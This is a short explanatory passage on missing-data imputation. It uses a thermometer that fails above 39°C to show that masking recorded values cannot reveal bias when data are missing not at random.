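Checking the imputation against known values has a similar limit. An analyst can hide some recorded temperatures and measure how accurately the model fills them in. But if the thermometer fails whenever a patient's temperature exceeds 39°C, the test will include only temperatures at or below 39°C, while all the missing ones will be higher. The model could pass the test and still be wrong about every gap. To find the error, the analyst would need other information, such as readings from a second thermometer for some patients.
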